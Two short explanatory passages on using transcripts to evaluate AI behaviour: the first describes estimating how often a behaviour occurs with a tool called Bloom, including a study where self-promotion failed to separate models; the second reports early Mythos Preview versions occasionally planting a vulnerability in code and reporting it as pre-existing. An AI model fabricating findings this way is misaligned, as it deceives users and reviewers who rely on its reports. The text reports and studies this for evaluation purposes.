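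One case is not enough to tell how common the behaviour is. To estimate that, a researcher can use Bloom to test the model in many similar situations, preferably alongside a comparison model. Gupta and colleagues did this with ten odd behaviours that they had instructed a model to show. For nine of them, Bloom's scores clearly separated that model from an ordinary one. The scores did not do so for the tenth, self-promotion, and the researchers learned why by reading the transcripts, where the ordinary model promoted itself just as often.

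Transcripts can also reveal problems with an agent's findings about code. When users asked early versions of Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities, the model occasionally inserted one into its copy of the software and reported it as if it had already been there. Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour of this kind in fewer than two in a million responses. A reproducer for such a bug could work on the altered copy, so a reviewer would have to test it on the original software or read the transcript to discover that the agent had planted the bug.
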